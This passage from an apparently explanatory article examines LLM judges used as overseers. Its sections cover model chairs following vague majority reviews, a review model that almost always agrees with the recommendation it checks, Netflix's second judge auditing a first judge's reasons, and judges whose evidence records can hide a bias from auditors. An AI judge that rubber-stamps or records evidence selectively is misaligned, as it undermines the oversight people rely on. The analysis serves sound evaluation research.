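In another task, the same models acted as chairs deciding whether a conference should accept a paper. Three vague reviews argued against the paper's real outcome and one specific review argued for it. Telling the chairs to weigh the arguments lowered the share that followed the vague majority from 48 to 28 per cent. But when the majority wrote specific reviews supporting the real outcome, the same instruction lowered agreement with the majority from 99 to 91 per cent. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a general reluctance to follow majorities.

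In this task, a program chair reviewed an area chair's recommendation and reached the same decision in 933 of 944 cases. When prompted to decide independently and to override recommendations based only on vote counts, it still agreed in 891 of 939. Adding a second model to review the first one's work may change very little.

### Review of a judge's reasoning at Netflix

A second judge can do more when it has human reasons to compare with. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that check the short texts Netflix shows with recommendations. One such text says a holiday romance is like a film the member has watched. A judge passes or fails the text on each of three required criteria and gives a reason each time.

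While the developers are tuning the first judge, the second judge checks whether the first judge and a human rater failed a text for the same reason. Another model then uses the mismatches, along with the first judge's wrong verdicts, to rewrite the first judge's rubric. In a test on 300 pairs of reasons, the second judge's decisions matched those of trained people 98.6 per cent of the time. But the two judges come from the same family of models, so they may share some errors.

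Kong and colleagues compared this method with one that rewrote the rubric using only wrong verdicts. Checking the reasons as well made the judge better at catching bad texts on two of the three criteria, though on one of those it also rejected more good texts. On the third, the original rubric left little room for improvement. This is evidence that checking reasons can improve verdicts, but it does not show that the reasons produced the verdicts.

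In production, the first judge works without the second. When it rejects a text, the system adds the judge's reason to the prompt for a new draft. It does this up to three times, then drops any text that still fails. The share of texts that eventually passed rose with each retry, but a new draft gets another chance to pass with the same judge whether or not the reason was useful. A comparison with retries that left out the reason would have measured how much the reason helped.

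Netflix also ran a five-week trial with tens of millions of members. Those who saw explanations that the judge had approved watched 0.2 per cent more titles that were new to them, and sessions in which members found something to play rose by 0.3 per cent. The comparison group saw no such explanations, so the trial measures the value of showing them. It does not isolate the value of the judge or of its reasons, and it provides no evidence about faithfulness.

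### Bias in the choice of evidence

None of these procedures guarantees that the record is a fair selection of the evidence. With the two answers about how long light takes to reach the Earth, a judge that favours A because it is short might record B's wrong figure for the Moon and leave out B's good explanation of the distances. Every quotation would be accurate and the verdict would follow from the record, but A's brevity would have determined what the judge recorded. An auditor who read only the record could not detect this.

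Records can lose important details even without such a preference. In a third task, Xie and colleagues had models write parliamentary reports from witnesses' evidence. Each main claim came with two limitations, such as a small sample. The reports left out both limitations for 47 per cent of the claims they cited, or 33 per cent when the prompt told the model to draw on evidence from all witnesses. The three annotators disagreed widely about what counted as a loss, so the absolute rates are uncertain. A judge that later ruled from such a report would have no information showing that the evidence was weak.

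Hiding labels until the record is complete would stop them from affecting it. In Tapwal and colleagues' published prompt, the judge can see the labels while it writes its notes, so their locked judges lacked this protection. Length and tone are harder to hide because they are part of the answers. Researchers could test their influence by having a judge record evidence for an answer and for a padded version of it, and comparing the records. Tapwal and colleagues report how such padding changed the verdicts and explanations, but not how it changed the notes.
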